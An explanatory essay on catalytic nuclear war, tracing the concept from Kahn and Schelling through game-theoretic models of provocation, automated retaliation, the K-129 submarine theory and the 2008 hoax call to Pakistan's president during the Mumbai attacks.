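# Catalytic Nuclear War and the Exploitation of Automated Retaliation by Third Parties

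## What a catalytic nuclear war is

A catalytic nuclear war is a nuclear war between two powers that a third party deliberately sets off. The third party, or catalyst, could be a state or a non-state group. Suppose a third party sets off a bomb in a port city of one nuclear power during a dispute with another. The government assumes that its rival did it and retaliates. The rival, which had no part in the bombing, strikes back, while the third party stays out of the fighting.

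Nuclear powers try to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. The catalyst exploits this threat by getting one power to carry it out against the other, so it does not need an arsenal capable of defeating either.

The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances without being used up. Peter Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, adds that a tiny amount of catalyst is often enough, so the metaphor also covers the mismatch between a small provocation and a very large war. The metaphor is inexact because a state that starts a nuclear war, unlike a chemical catalyst, risks retaliation if anyone finds out. The state hopes to come through unharmed, but the definition doesn't require that it does. A chemical catalyst also only speeds up a reaction that the ingredients were already disposed to undergo, and the political version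 likewise seems to need two powers that already fear each other. It is hard to see, for example, how anyone could provoke a nuclear exchange between Britain and France.

### The debate of about 1960

Strategists took up the idea when they feared that many more countries would soon acquire nuclear weapons. They called this the nth-country problem, and Albert Wohlstetter's *Foreign Affairs* article *Nuclear sharing* (1961) has "the N+1 country" in its title. In *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the government science adviser Jerome Wiesner wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union already had enough nuclear explosives to kill each other several times over and were fast acquiring the means to deliver them. He wrote that the prospect of other nations getting such weapons added to the nightmare. According to Hayes, American strategists of the time thought of China as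 the "small" nuclear state. They worried that it might come out of a Soviet-American war as the least damaged country and so gain relative power.

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who founded the Hudson Institute. His *Some Problems in the Near Future* (Kahn, 1962), an extract from his book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, lists ten dangers of a world with many nuclear powers, ending with "Catalytic and Anonymous War". Kahn wrote that the spread of nuclear weapons would enable many nations, and in some cases pressure them, to make an existing crisis worse or to "touch off a war between two other powers" for their own ends.

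In Kahn's main example, missiles from Polaris-type submarines, which fire from underwater, destroy two of a nation's cities. Several countries own such submarines, so the victim presumably cannot tell which of them fired. Kahn pointed out that an obvious suspect could make the attack safer for a third power, because the victim would look no further. He added that suitcase bombs would let private groups provoke a war between nations. Elsewhere in the same list, he imagined the price of a weapon falling to $100,000 or so, within reach of a determined member of the middle class.

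No such market ever appeared, and the thirty or forty years that Kahn guessed the world might have before its system reached breaking point have passed. He offered a few scenarios for catalytic war but did not claim to have shown that it was likely. He said the possibilities were so complicated that one would have to work through many scenarios to get a feeling for them.

In *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts and summaries, John Wohlstetter (2010) lists the four categories of war in Kahn's 1962 book as inadvertent war, war by miscalculation, calculated war and catalytic war, which is "started by a third party, as in World War I". World War I fits this definition only loosely, because although Serbia's quarrel with Austria-Hungary drew in Russia and Germany, Serbia hardly planned a general European war and suffered terribly in it.

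In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling used the word "mischief" rather than "catalytic". He treated mischief together with accidents and false alarms because he thought they all led to war by the same route. He complained that novelists had so far worked out that route in more detail than analysts had. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, as Schelling retold it, Albania bombs Naples, a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Schelling suspected that this was too easy. A bomb in the wrong place starts a general war only if some government then decides to fire, so he asked what could bring a government to that decision.

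Schelling argued that a frightened government compares the war it might start with the war it thinks may be about to come anyway, on worse terms, rather than with peace. Firing can then look like the cautious choice, but only if striking first brings a great advantage and each side knows that the other is thinking about that advantage too. Without the advantage, the pressure to fire disappears. A country whose weapons can survive a surprise attack can wait for better evidence, and its rival, knowing this, has less reason to panic. Schelling found it hard to imagine how mischief could produce full-scale war "if it were not for the urgency of getting in quick".

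This is a strong argument, but it fits best when the evidence of an attack is ambiguous. Schelling had in mind cases where an hour's delay might show that there was no attack at all. In Kahn's example, two cities are in ruins, so the government knows that somebody attacked but not who. Waiting helps the government only if an investigation can identify the attacker.

*A theory of catalytic war* (Donald Kobe, 1962), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, presented a mathematical model of the idea. According to Hayes, Kobe derived matrices, or tables of values, for each country, covering suspicion, retaliation, destruction, the utility of catalytic war, and casualties. In *On Escalation and Deterrence*, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool (1961) observed that writers on deterrence concentrated on the deliberate strategic strike and added accidental and catalytic war "as afterthoughts".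 Pool did not object to this low ranking, but he thought everyone else was neglecting by far the most important case, a limited war growing into a larger one.

### Accidental war, inadvertent war and the catalytic posture

In an accidental war, a government mistakes a signal nobody intended, such as a false alarm or a weapon that goes off by mistake, for an attack. Schelling mentioned the worry that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen. A deliberate fake may look much the same to the officer at the screen, but catalytic war differs from accidental war because the catalyst can wait for a crisis, study how the victim reacts and send the signal most likely to convince it.

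*Inadvertent War* (Glenn Scheideler, 2013) defines inadvertent war as war that neither side wanted and that results from a crisis between them. For example, one side puts its forces on alert as a precaution, and the other reads this as preparation for an attack and does the same. No outsider need be involved. Writers do not use the term consistently. Kahn's "inadvertent war" meant war by accident, and Scheideler's definition is closer to Kahn's war by miscalculation. Hayes uses the term broadly enough to include false warnings, accidental explosions and wars between two hostile states set off by a terrorist attack.

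Intention matters most in that last case. A group might explode a nuclear device only to kill people in one country, and the explosion might then lead to a war between that country and its rival. Hayes discusses this under the heading of catalytic war, but on the definition above it is catalytic only if the group meant to cause the war. The distinction matters for judging how likely such wars are, because a group that wants to hurt one country would probably plan differently from one that wants two countries to destroy each other.

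Two other kinds of provocation resemble catalytic war but are not cases of it. Kahn described "arranged accidents", in which a large power arranges or counterfeits a missile launch by a small one and uses the incident as an excuse to disarm the small power by force. The deception is the same as in a catalytic war, but there are only two parties, and the deceiver intends to do the fighting itself. In Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, which Schelling admired, an American general tries to commit his own country to a war with Russia, so the provocation comes from an insider rather than a third party.

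The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in yet another sense. In his account of how regional powers use their arsenals, a state with a "catalytic posture" has a small and often undeclared nuclear force. In a crisis, it hints that it may reveal or use that force unless a stronger patron, usually the United States, comes to its aid. His cases are Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. The state wants the patron to step in as a mediator or protector before the crisis gets worse. It acts openly, since the threat works only if the patron knows who is making it, and it does not want two other powers to fight a nuclear war.

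### Command, warning and retaliation

Schelling's "urgency of getting in quick" depends on how nuclear powers organise their forces. Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives the usual standard for such a system, the "always-never" criteria. The weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority orders their use, and must never be used by accident or without authority. A catalyst that deceives a president can get around the second criterion without breaking it, because the president's order is still authorised.

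Early warning systems are the satellites and radars that detect missile launches before the warheads arrive. Schelling described the American system as of 1960, part of which was still planned. It consisted of radar, infrared sensors on satellites to spot missiles while their engines burned, and a "bomb-alarm" network to report nuclear explosions on American soil the instant they occurred. The system was meant to provide a few minutes' warning. To use those minutes, a state must be willing to launch on warning, which means firing in response to early warning before any warhead has exploded. Schelling saw that a government that fires at once may start a war over a false alarm, while one that waits may lose its forces if the alarm was real. The alternative was to spend the money on weapons that could survive an attack, in hardened silos or in submarines.

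A government whose missiles are safe on submarines still has a reason to hurry if it fears decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation. One remedy is to authorise lower commanders in advance to fire under certain conditions. Another is automated retaliation, a system that orders, or clears the way for, a nuclear response once set conditions (its trigger rule) are met, with little or no further human decision. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, which Russia inherited.

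American strategists had considered the extreme version in theory. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), as Wohlstetter summarises it, Kahn discussed a "Doomsday Machine" that would answer certain provocations by destroying the world automatically. The same book lists six qualities that a deterrent should have, including "inexorable" and "controllable". A fully automatic device would be highly inexorable but poorly controllable. Schelling touched on the same difficulty when he remarked that the person in charge might prove "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as fast as a computer. Someone who wants certain retaliation could take this as a reason to remove the person from the decision, but the same hesitation could prevent a mistaken response if the attack is fake.

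### The four links

A catalyst's scheme can be broken into four links, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. Somebody must have a motive for wanting the war and the means to provoke it.
2. That party must stage an attack, and the victim must believe in it.
3. The victim must blame its rival.
4. The victim must retaliate before the truth emerges.

The second link covers both real explosions whose source is in doubt, as in Kahn's submarine case, and forged warnings, which have to persuade the victim that missiles are coming when none are. Forging a warning kills fewer people and perhaps costs less money. But the victim learns the truth when nothing lands, so the fourth link has to hold within minutes, whereas after a real explosion the deception can last as long as the culprit stays hidden.

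The Modern War Institute article recounts a 2016 episode that followed the catalytic pattern partway. A website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction. The minister had believed the report and directed his anger at Israel, but he only sent a tweet, and there was time for the correction to arrive. It is unclear whether the people behind the website wanted a war. The article calls the episode a modern spin on the concept, which seems about right.

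Because every link has to hold, the chance of success falls quickly as links are added. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose that a catalyst stages an attack, that the victim believes it with probability 0.5, that a victim who believes it blames the rival with probability 0.4, and that a victim who does both retaliates in time with probability 0.1. The scheme then works once in fifty attempts (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02). At the height of a crisis, when leaders expect an attack and already have the rival in mind, the three figures might rise to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The chance of success would then be 0.32, sixteen times as high. The links are likely to strengthen together in this way, which is perhaps why Kahn spoke of aggravating a crisis before he spoke of starting a war.

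No catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred. James Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, says that many people during the Cold War considered the concept unworkable, but he argues that digital technology is making it more plausible. According to Hayes, the fear of a Chinese plot faded in the 1960s, once it became clear that either superpower could devastate the catalyst in return. Concern about catalytic war revived at the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet collapse left several new states with nuclear weapons on their soil and India, Pakistan and North Korea built forces of their own. The absence of such a war does not settle whether one is possible, because it is equally consistent with the scheme being unworkable and with nobody yet having had a good enough reason to try it.

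## Who would start a war between others, and when it would pay

In the early literature, the suspected instigator was usually a weak state that would gain relative power if its two strong enemies wrecked each other. Hayes treats Kobe's 1962 essay as the classic statement of this reasoning.

The names of Kobe's matrices suggest how such a state might calculate. It would first estimate which countries would be suspected by country A if someone bombed it, and how strongly. It would then estimate whether A would retaliate against its main suspect, how much destruction and how many deaths would follow, and what the outcome would be worth. The catalyst could also compare targets, since A might suspect B more than B would suspect A. Suppose A would blame B for an anonymous attack with probability 0.7, while B would blame A with probability only 0.3. The catalyst would then do better to bomb A, even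 if it hates B more.

Hayes applies the suspicion matrix to Northeast Asia. If outsiders staged a nuclear attack in China, suspicion of sponsorship might fall on Russia, the United States or North Korea. If they staged it in Japan, it might fall on South Korea, China, North Korea or Russia. Putting numbers in the matrix is difficult because no government publishes how readily it would blame its neighbours, and the answer could change within a week of a crisis. A state that relied on the matrix would be risking its survival on guesses about whom other governments would suspect.

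### Why many strategists doubted it

In *How do non-state entities ... impact escalation and deterrence?*, Anna Péczeli (2023) gives the main reasons many scholars doubted the strategy. The catalyst could expect serious retaliation if the superpowers discovered the plot. Improved early-warning systems and direct communication channels between Washington and Moscow also made such a plan very difficult to carry out. Hayes thinks it would be "highly irrational" for a nuclear-armed state to attempt a catalytic strike if other nuclear powers can hit it in return.

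Even if nobody ever found out who started the war, the catalyst would still have to live with its effects. Fallout crosses borders, and China, the favourite suspect around 1960, had a very long border with the Soviet Union. A large nuclear war would also destroy markets, suppliers and sources of food that neutral countries depend on, and greater relative power would be of little use to a government that could not feed its own population.

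The catalyst also cannot control the size of the war once the first power fires. If the two powers stop after a few explosions, both survive, with good reason to find out who tricked them and plenty of weapons left to retaliate. If they keep fighting, the damage to everyone else grows. The catalyst needs a war big enough to cripple both rivals but small enough to spare itself.

The catalyst needs to fool only one of the two governments. The second power knows that it did not attack, but once the first has retaliated against it, it has suffered a real attack and may hit back even if it understands how the mistake arose. The second power still makes the scheme harder, because it has every reason to deny responsibility and help find the culprit before the first power fires.

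Interest in the question continued after the early debate, and *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), edited by Graham Allison, Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye, includes a chapter by Henry Rowen called "Catalytic Nuclear War". Brett Mann (1987), in a review of the book, noted that the editors had added owls to the standard hawks and doves. Owls worry about wars that start through accident or loss of control. Catalytic war fits this category only for the two powers that fight, since the third party starts it deliberately.

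### When acting would pay

The catalyst's choice can be put into a short formula. Let p be the chance that the war follows, and G the catalyst's net gain if it does, after subtracting fallout, lost trade and the risk that someone later discovers the truth. If the war does not follow, let q be the chance of exposure and L the loss that exposure brings. Doing nothing is worth zero, so acting pays only if

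pG > (1 − p)qL.

When G is positive, this rearranges to

p > qL / (G + qL).

The numbers in the following table are assumed, purely for illustration.

| Catalyst | G | q | L | Acting pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with much to lose | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | p is above 0.83 |
| The same state, very well hidden | 1 | 0.02 | 10 | p is above 0.17 |
| Group with nothing to lose | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | p is above 0 |
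| State that the war would harm | −1 | 0.5 | 10 | never |

With the assumed figures for the four links, the scheme would work with probability 0.02 in calm times and 0.32 at the height of a crisis. Both are far below 0.83, but the well-hidden state would still find the scheme worthwhile in the crisis, though not in calm times. A reliable method of identifying attackers could therefore deter that state even if it did nothing to stop the attack.

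If G is negative, a state never gains by acting, however good the odds. Most states are probably in this position. Exposure doesn't affect their decision, because they would not want the war even if they could start it with no risk of being discovered.

The threshold of zero for a group with nothing to lose leaves out the cost of the attempt. If that cost is a tenth of G, p must exceed 0.1 for the attempt to be worthwhile. In calm times, when p is 0.02, the group would do better to spend its money on something else.

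The formula also implies that surer retaliation by the target makes starting a war more attractive to a catalyst. For the first state in the table, raising p from 0.32 to 0.9 cuts the overall chance of exposure, (1 − p)q, from 34 per cent to 5 per cent and turns an expected loss of 3.08 into an expected gain of 0.4. Governments usually want a reputation for certain retaliation because it frightens their rivals, but it doesn't frighten a catalyst who expects the retaliation to hit somebody else. Automating the decision might raise p further by removing the people who could hesitate.

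### States with two rivals

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the international relations theorist John Mearsheimer calls a conventional version of the weak state's strategy "bait and bleed". A state induces its rivals to fight a long war of attrition against each other while it stays out and preserves its own strength. His example is Catherine the Great, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was trying to push Austria and Prussia into the affairs of revolutionary France, because she had unfinished business of her own and wanted them occupied. Both countries were at war with France by the following year, but they had their own quarrels with the revolutionaries, and her urging may have made little difference.

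Mearsheimer distinguishes this from "bloodletting", in which a state only prolongs a war its rivals have already begun. Harry Truman, then a senator, notoriously suggested in 1941 that the United States help whichever of Germany and the Soviet Union was losing, so that they would kill as many of each other as possible.

Catherine's scheme is good evidence that rulers have wanted their rivals to fight each other, but it was far more attractive than a catalytic nuclear war would be. She could urge Vienna and Berlin on through ordinary diplomacy, so exposure would have done her little harm, and L in the formula was small. G was clearly positive, since a distant war of muskets and cannon would not ruin Russia. A modern state cannot assume that L would be small or G positive in a nuclear war.

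The evidence for China's intentions is much weaker. Hayes describes an American fear and cites no Chinese plan. He thinks the fear partly reflected a dismissive American view of how rationally a nuclear-armed leadership would act when facing an overwhelming enemy. China soon had two such enemies aiming at its cities and nuclear forces. The fear receded as China settled for a small deterrent and, after the Cultural Revolution, toned down its nuclear threats. Its lasting practical effect was to give Washington and Moscow a shared reason to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

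A state might more plausibly want a smaller war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) considers a third party that sees tension rising between two of its nuclear-armed adversaries and sets off a crisis or conflict, expecting to benefit when they turn on each other. If the two are already fighting a limited conventional war, the third party might interfere with one side's autonomous weapons so that they attack targets both sides had so far spared. Here G could well be positive, because the third party wants only a conventional fight. The nuclear danger arises because it cannot guarantee that the fight will stay conventional.

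The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) also considers a state that gives a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group and uses the group as its surrogate. The risk that American investigators would identify the weapon's origin discourages such a transfer, but it might also lead the state to alter the weapon to hide its origin or to implicate a different nuclear state. Implicating another state comes close to catalytic war, though the committee describes this as something a state might do, not something any state has planned.

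### Groups with less to lose

According to Péczeli, American intelligence agencies in the 1970s and 1980s thought that terrorists might become technically able to explode a nuclear bomb but probably wouldn't want to, because mass killing would lose them public sympathy. Analysts mostly held this view until the 1990s, when Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda seemed intent on mass casualties. Péczeli adds that some groups might prefer chaos, and that threats to their survival would not deter them. For such a group, L is close to zero.

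Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, made the most serious known attempt to buy a warhead. Hayes reports that it placed members in Japan's nuclear industry and tried to get uranium from Australia, but had no realistic chance of building a weapon with its own skills. From 1992, its leaders built up black-market contacts in Russia. In 1994, while the Russian nuclear complex was in post-Soviet chaos, a member known to want a warhead visited Moscow several times with $15 million in cash. The cult also looked for expertise and technology at the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre.

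All this is strong evidence that Aum wanted a nuclear weapon, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to set two nuclear powers against each other. Hayes cites no plan to do so. An apocalyptic group might welcome such a war, but it might equally use its only bomb on its existing enemies.

Al Qaeda shows the same gap. According to the National Academies, it tested implosion designs with inert material in Afghanistan and tried to steal nuclear material and recruit scientists. The committee knew of no terrorist group that had acquired a nuclear weapon, an improvised nuclear device or even a device for scattering radioactive material in the fifteen years after 2008. A survey that Hayes cites found eighty actual or planned attacks on nuclear facilities between 1961 and 2016. Religious groups accounted for 11 per cent and state-sponsored ones for 1 per cent, while ethnic nationalists and secular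 utopians each made up about a quarter. These categories describe the attackers' ideology, so they don't show whether any attacker hoped for a war between states.

Another reason not to take the threshold of zero too literally is that the groups most able to carry out a nuclear attack may be among those with the most reason to hesitate. Gary Ackerman, a terrorism researcher whose work Hayes uses, argues that a group attempting a nuclear project needs substantial resources, a safe haven, expertise and the ability to plan over decades. A group with a safe haven and a long-term plan has something to lose. Hayes thinks that a group behind a nuclear attack is almost certain to be found and destroyed, unless the attack annihilates the government that would search for it.

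Timing is a similar problem. Hayes contrasts patient groups, which pursue long-term strategic aims, with opportunists, who want quick results. He expects opportunists to be less likely to wait for a crisis between states or to care about effects beyond the immediate victims. But a crisis raises p, so a successful catalyst would probably need both patience and indifference to its own survival.

The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw told Hayes that conventional terrorism seems to serve most groups "well enough", and that their nuclear activity has so far been mostly rhetoric. But Johnson argues that a group may now find it easier to provoke a nuclear war by other means than to acquire or build a nuclear device. If he is right, an attempt would take fewer resources and depend less on having a safe haven. In 2008, a single hoax telephone call that required almost no resources reached the president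 of a nuclear-armed state.

### Militants between India and Pakistan

Militants in South Asia provide the best evidence of a third party that gains from hostility between two nuclear powers. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2012), describes how Pakistan's president Pervez Musharraf sent troops to the Afghan border and tried to suppress militant groups after the attacks of September 2001. That December, militants attacked the Indian Parliament. India mobilised for war, and Musharraf moved his troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Militants attacked Mumbai in November 2008, when another Pakistani president wanted better relations with India.

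The economists Baliga and Sjöström say that Pakistan's military intelligence service, the Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), sponsored the militants. To them, the militants seem to inflame the conflict deliberately, partly because they see India as an implacable enemy and partly because a hostile border eases the pressure on them. The militants also had some interest in concealment. Hayes notes that the controller of the Mumbai attack tried to ensure that no attacker survived.

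A group with this motive benefits from mobilisation and perhaps from a limited war, but it would hardly benefit from a nuclear war, which would devastate the country that shelters it. So the militants probably don't meet the definition of a catalyst, but they show that a small group can make two nuclear-armed states mobilise, and they have a reason to do it again.

Baliga and Sjöström built a mathematical model to find out when such a provocation works. Two leaders, A and B, each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. The hawkish action could be anything from buying weapons to an act of war. Each leader's payoff is as follows.

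| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is hawkish | −c | μ − c |
| Leader is dovish | −d | 0 |

Here c is the leader's cost of acting aggressively, which the rival doesn't know. The advantage of being aggressive towards a peaceful rival is μ, and d is the harm of being caught out by an aggressive one. If a leader thinks that the rival will be hawkish with probability h, then being hawkish is better whenever

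μ − c + (d − μ)h > 0.

When d is greater than μ, each leader becomes more inclined to be aggressive as the other does. Economists call such actions strategic complements. Leaders with c below μ are always hawkish, those with c above d are always dovish, and those in between match what they expect their rival to do.

The third player is a provocateur in country A. Everyone knows he wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. He knows his own leader's value of c, which B does not, and his only possible action is to send a public message. Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000 is one of the paper's examples.

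In an example that again uses assumed numbers, μ = 2, d = 6, and c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Without a provocateur, leaders with c up to 3.33 are hawkish, so each leader has a one-in-three chance of facing a hawkish rival. Leader A, with c = 4, would do worse by 0.67 as a hawk and so stays dovish.

Now the provocateur acts. B knows the provocateur would do so only if it made A hawkish, so B expects A to be hawkish and becomes hawkish too, unless B's own c is above 6. The chance that B is hawkish is now 0.6, which makes being hawkish better for A by 0.4. A therefore becomes hawkish, and each leader is right to fear the other.

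In this example, the provocateur acts only when A's c lies between about 3.4 and 4.4. If c is lower, A would be hawkish anyway, and the provocation would only make B more dangerous. If c is higher, A would stay dovish while B turned hawkish, which is the worst result for the provocateur. He therefore acts only about one time in ten, but the chance that both leaders are hawkish rises from 11 to 18 per cent.

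Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), an account of the research for general readers, describes the target as a leader who is dovish, but not too dovish. It says that no terrorist attacks preceded the Pakistani army's attack at Kargil in 1999, and explains that the ISI did not need to provoke India because it knew the army would act anyway. This fits the model, but one period without attacks is weak evidence, since the militants could have had many other reasons to hold back.

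Baliga and Sjöström also prove that the provocateur makes every type of leader worse off, including the hawks who share his aims. He does harm even when he doesn't act, because B then learns that A is not one of the moderates he would have provoked. Those moderates would have been peaceful without him, so B has more reason to expect a hawk.

The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that governments can always defeat terrorism by refusing to respond as the terrorists want. Baliga and Sjöström reply that no leader gains by ignoring the provocateur alone, because the rival's hostility has become real. The two leaders could agree to stand down together, but an appeal for calm doesn't reveal who is sincere, because both hawks and doves would like the other side to stand down. This gives sceptics less reason to be confident in direct communication channels, which help most when they carry evidence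 that a guilty government could not have produced.

Domestic politics can make a provocation impossible to ignore, even in theory, if a leader gains enough popularity by responding aggressively and some further technical conditions hold. But a provocateur who doesn't know his leader's preferences may misjudge them and bring about the one-sided result he most wants to avoid. He is more likely to benefit when tension is already high.

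All this supports the view that a small third party can push two frightened governments towards conflict, but it is not a theory of catalytic nuclear war. Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur acts openly and wants the other country to back down, whereas a catalyst acts in secret and wants both countries to fire.

The results also depend on the actions being strategic complements. If μ is greater than d, they are strategic substitutes, so a leader who expects aggression becomes more inclined to back down, and a hawkish provocateur has no influence. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2016) use a related bargaining model and find that actions are strategic substitutes if conflict is very destructive or moving first brings only a small advantage. Few conflicts would be more destructive than a nuclear war, so two nuclear rivals may be harder to provoke than the 2012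 model suggests. But a government that believes warheads are already on their way no longer thinks it can avoid that destruction by backing down. A catalyst would therefore do better to convince its victim that the war has begun than to make it angry.

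## How a false attack could be staged

A catalyst could try to convince a government that war has begun by carrying out a real nuclear attack and disguising its origin, putting false data into the systems that warn of attack, or feeding false information to leaders and the public. The resources required range from a nuclear weapon for a disguised attack to perhaps only a telephone for a false story.

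### A real attack in disguise

To disguise a real attack, a catalyst needs a working weapon, a way to deliver it unseen and some reason for the victim to suspect its rival. A bomb hidden in a ship or a lorry involves no launch that satellites could detect, although investigators may learn something about its origin from the debris. A missile is easier to detect, and its launch point usually reveals which country fired it unless it was launched from the open sea, which is presumably why Kahn chose submarines for his example.

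The disguise must also fit whatever the victim knows about its rival's weapons, where they are, and whether the rest of the rival's forces are preparing to fight. A single explosion is a strange way to begin a nuclear war, because it leaves the victim with both the ability to retaliate and a strong reason to. A government that stopped to think might therefore doubt that its rival was responsible. It would have less reason for doubt if the explosion destroyed the capital and looked like an attempt at decapitation.

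The best-known claim that somebody tried such a scheme concerns K-129, a Soviet Golf-class missile submarine that sank in the Pacific in 1968 with all 98 men aboard. *Red Star Rogue* (2005), by the former American submariner Kenneth Sewell and the journalist Clint Richmond, claims that it sank while trying to fire a nuclear missile, most likely at Pearl Harbor. A summary quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog on nuclear policy, says that the submarine was imitating a Chinese one, almost certainly to start a war between China and the United States. According to *Deep Secrets*, a review of the book in The Moscow Times, Sewell blames Politburo hardliners who wanted to prevent better relations with the United States and a more liberal Soviet society.

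If this were true, it would be an attempt at catalytic nuclear war by a faction inside a superpower. Specialists have found little reason to believe it. The blog's author, a scholar of the Chinese nuclear programme, points out that American intelligence knew in 1968 that China had no missiles for its own Golf submarine. The Americans would therefore have ruled out China and suspected the Soviet navy, which had designed the Golf. He adds that Gary Weir, a historian at the US Naval Historical Center, found massive problems with the book's thesis.

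The plan's flaws don't prove that nobody tried it, since the plotters might not have known what the Americans knew. But the wreck's position also counts against the story. The CIA's *The Glomar Explorer*, a review of later work on the subject, puts the wreck about 1,500 miles northwest of Hawaii, far from the waters off Hawaii where the submarine supposedly surfaced to fire. It calls the idea that K-129 had "gone rogue" unlikely.

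The CIA is not a neutral source, because it secretly raised part of the submarine and declassified an internal account of the operation only in 2010. The long secrecy probably helped such theories spread. But Norman Polmar and Michael White, who wrote a history of the salvage, based their view on declassified acoustic data and interviews with the salvage ship's crew. According to The Tides of History's *Book Review* (2025), they spent more than a chapter debunking the wilder theories about the submarine and its recovery.

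### The telephone call of November 2008

A catalyst that lies to a government needs a story that fits current events and a way to reach somebody important. The lie also has to survive some simple checks. Officials can call the supposed speaker back, ask the rival or a friendly government whether the story is true, and see whether the rival's forces are moving. They will often have time, because a threat of war, unlike a warning of missiles in flight, doesn't require a response within minutes.

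The hoax call of 2008 succeeded because officials skipped the checks. On 26 November, gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, began a three-day attack on Mumbai that killed 172 people. Late on 28 November, during the siege, a man pretending to be India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story, reported that the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory words and threatened military action unless Pakistan immediately acted against the supposed perpetrators.

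Zardari's staff should have taken down the number and the message, consulted the foreign ministry and the diplomatic mission, and then called back, but according to Dawn's sources they did none of this. The prime minister hurried back to the capital, and the government sent the air force chief's plane to Delhi to collect the foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, who was visiting India. Fighter jets patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi with live ammunition. A senior security official also spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. A diplomat who knew about the calls confirmed Dawn's report to Reuters, in an article carried by RFE/RL.

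Pakistani officials then telephoned Washington, Beijing and the Gulf states to say that India had decided on war. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had heard the opposite from Indian leaders for two days. Rediff's *'Pakistan feared India was going to war after 26/11'* (2011), an article on her memoirs, says she tried to call Mukherjee, could not reach him, and began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing to attack. He eventually called back from his constituency and asked whether he would be there campaigning if his country were about to start a war. By late Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the hoax, the tension had eased.

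It is hard to say how close this came to war. One of the American officials interviewed for *The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon, 2012) said that the fake call "changed everything" and risked events spinning out of control. Officials in Washington feared that Pakistan would attack first to forestall an Indian attack. But most of them thought the Mumbai crisis as a whole was less dangerous than the India-Pakistan crises of 1999 and 2001–02, and Nayak and Krepon give much of the credit for its peaceful end to Indian leaders who did not want a war. The military steps that Dawn described involved aircraft and troops, not nuclear weapons.

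A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Pakistan over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. Investigators told the newspaper that he had made the calls from Hyderabad jail on a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card. He tried to reach at least four people that night.

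| Person he tried to reach | What their staff did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee (the caller posed as Zardari) | Began to verify his identity and promised a return call | Not connected |
| Zardari | Skipped the usual checks | Connected |
| General Kayani, Pakistan's army chief | Not known | Connected, according to the investigators |
| Rice | Screened the call | Not connected |

The man needed no inside help or special equipment. He succeeded in Islamabad because staff there did not follow the routine procedures that stopped him in Delhi and Washington.

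Dawn reported at the time that Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted that staff had verified the call and that the caller ID showed an official number at the Indian ministry. The investigators later concluded that the ministry had made that call to check on the man who had asked for Mukherjee. If they were right, India's precaution made the hoax look more genuine to officials in Islamabad.

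The identification of Sheikh is fairly convincing but not certain. It comes from unnamed investigators, and the army's spokesman said he thought the report of a call to Kayani could not be true. But intelligence agencies raided the jail the next morning, and a senior prison official confirmed that Sheikh had been hiding phones and SIM cards there. The investigators said that he wanted to raise tension between the two countries, but did not say that he wanted a nuclear war. Dawn could not establish whether he acted alone or with guidance from a Lashkar-e-Taiba leader.

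In *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), Mukherjee denied making the call and said he had last spoken to Zardari in May. But US Embassy New Delhi's *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008), a confidential cable to Washington, records that a senior official in his ministry told American diplomats on 1 December that the call had taken place. She corrected herself two days later. The embassy suspected that she had drawn the wrong conclusion from talking points prepared in case Mukherjee had to take a call from Zardari. The error did little harm by then, but on the night of the hoax it would have given Washington false confirmation that the threat was real.

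A real call may also have made the fake one more alarming. Mukherjee spoke to Qureshi by telephone on the same evening. According to Rice, Mukherjee later told her that Qureshi had misunderstood some stern words, and that he had said Pakistan was leaving India "no choice but to go to war". According to the embassy's cable, however, Mukherjee made no threats, and Qureshi confirmed this to the press. If Rice's memory is accurate, Pakistan's foreign minister heard a genuine warning within hours of the president hearing a false one, and each would have made the other easier to believe.

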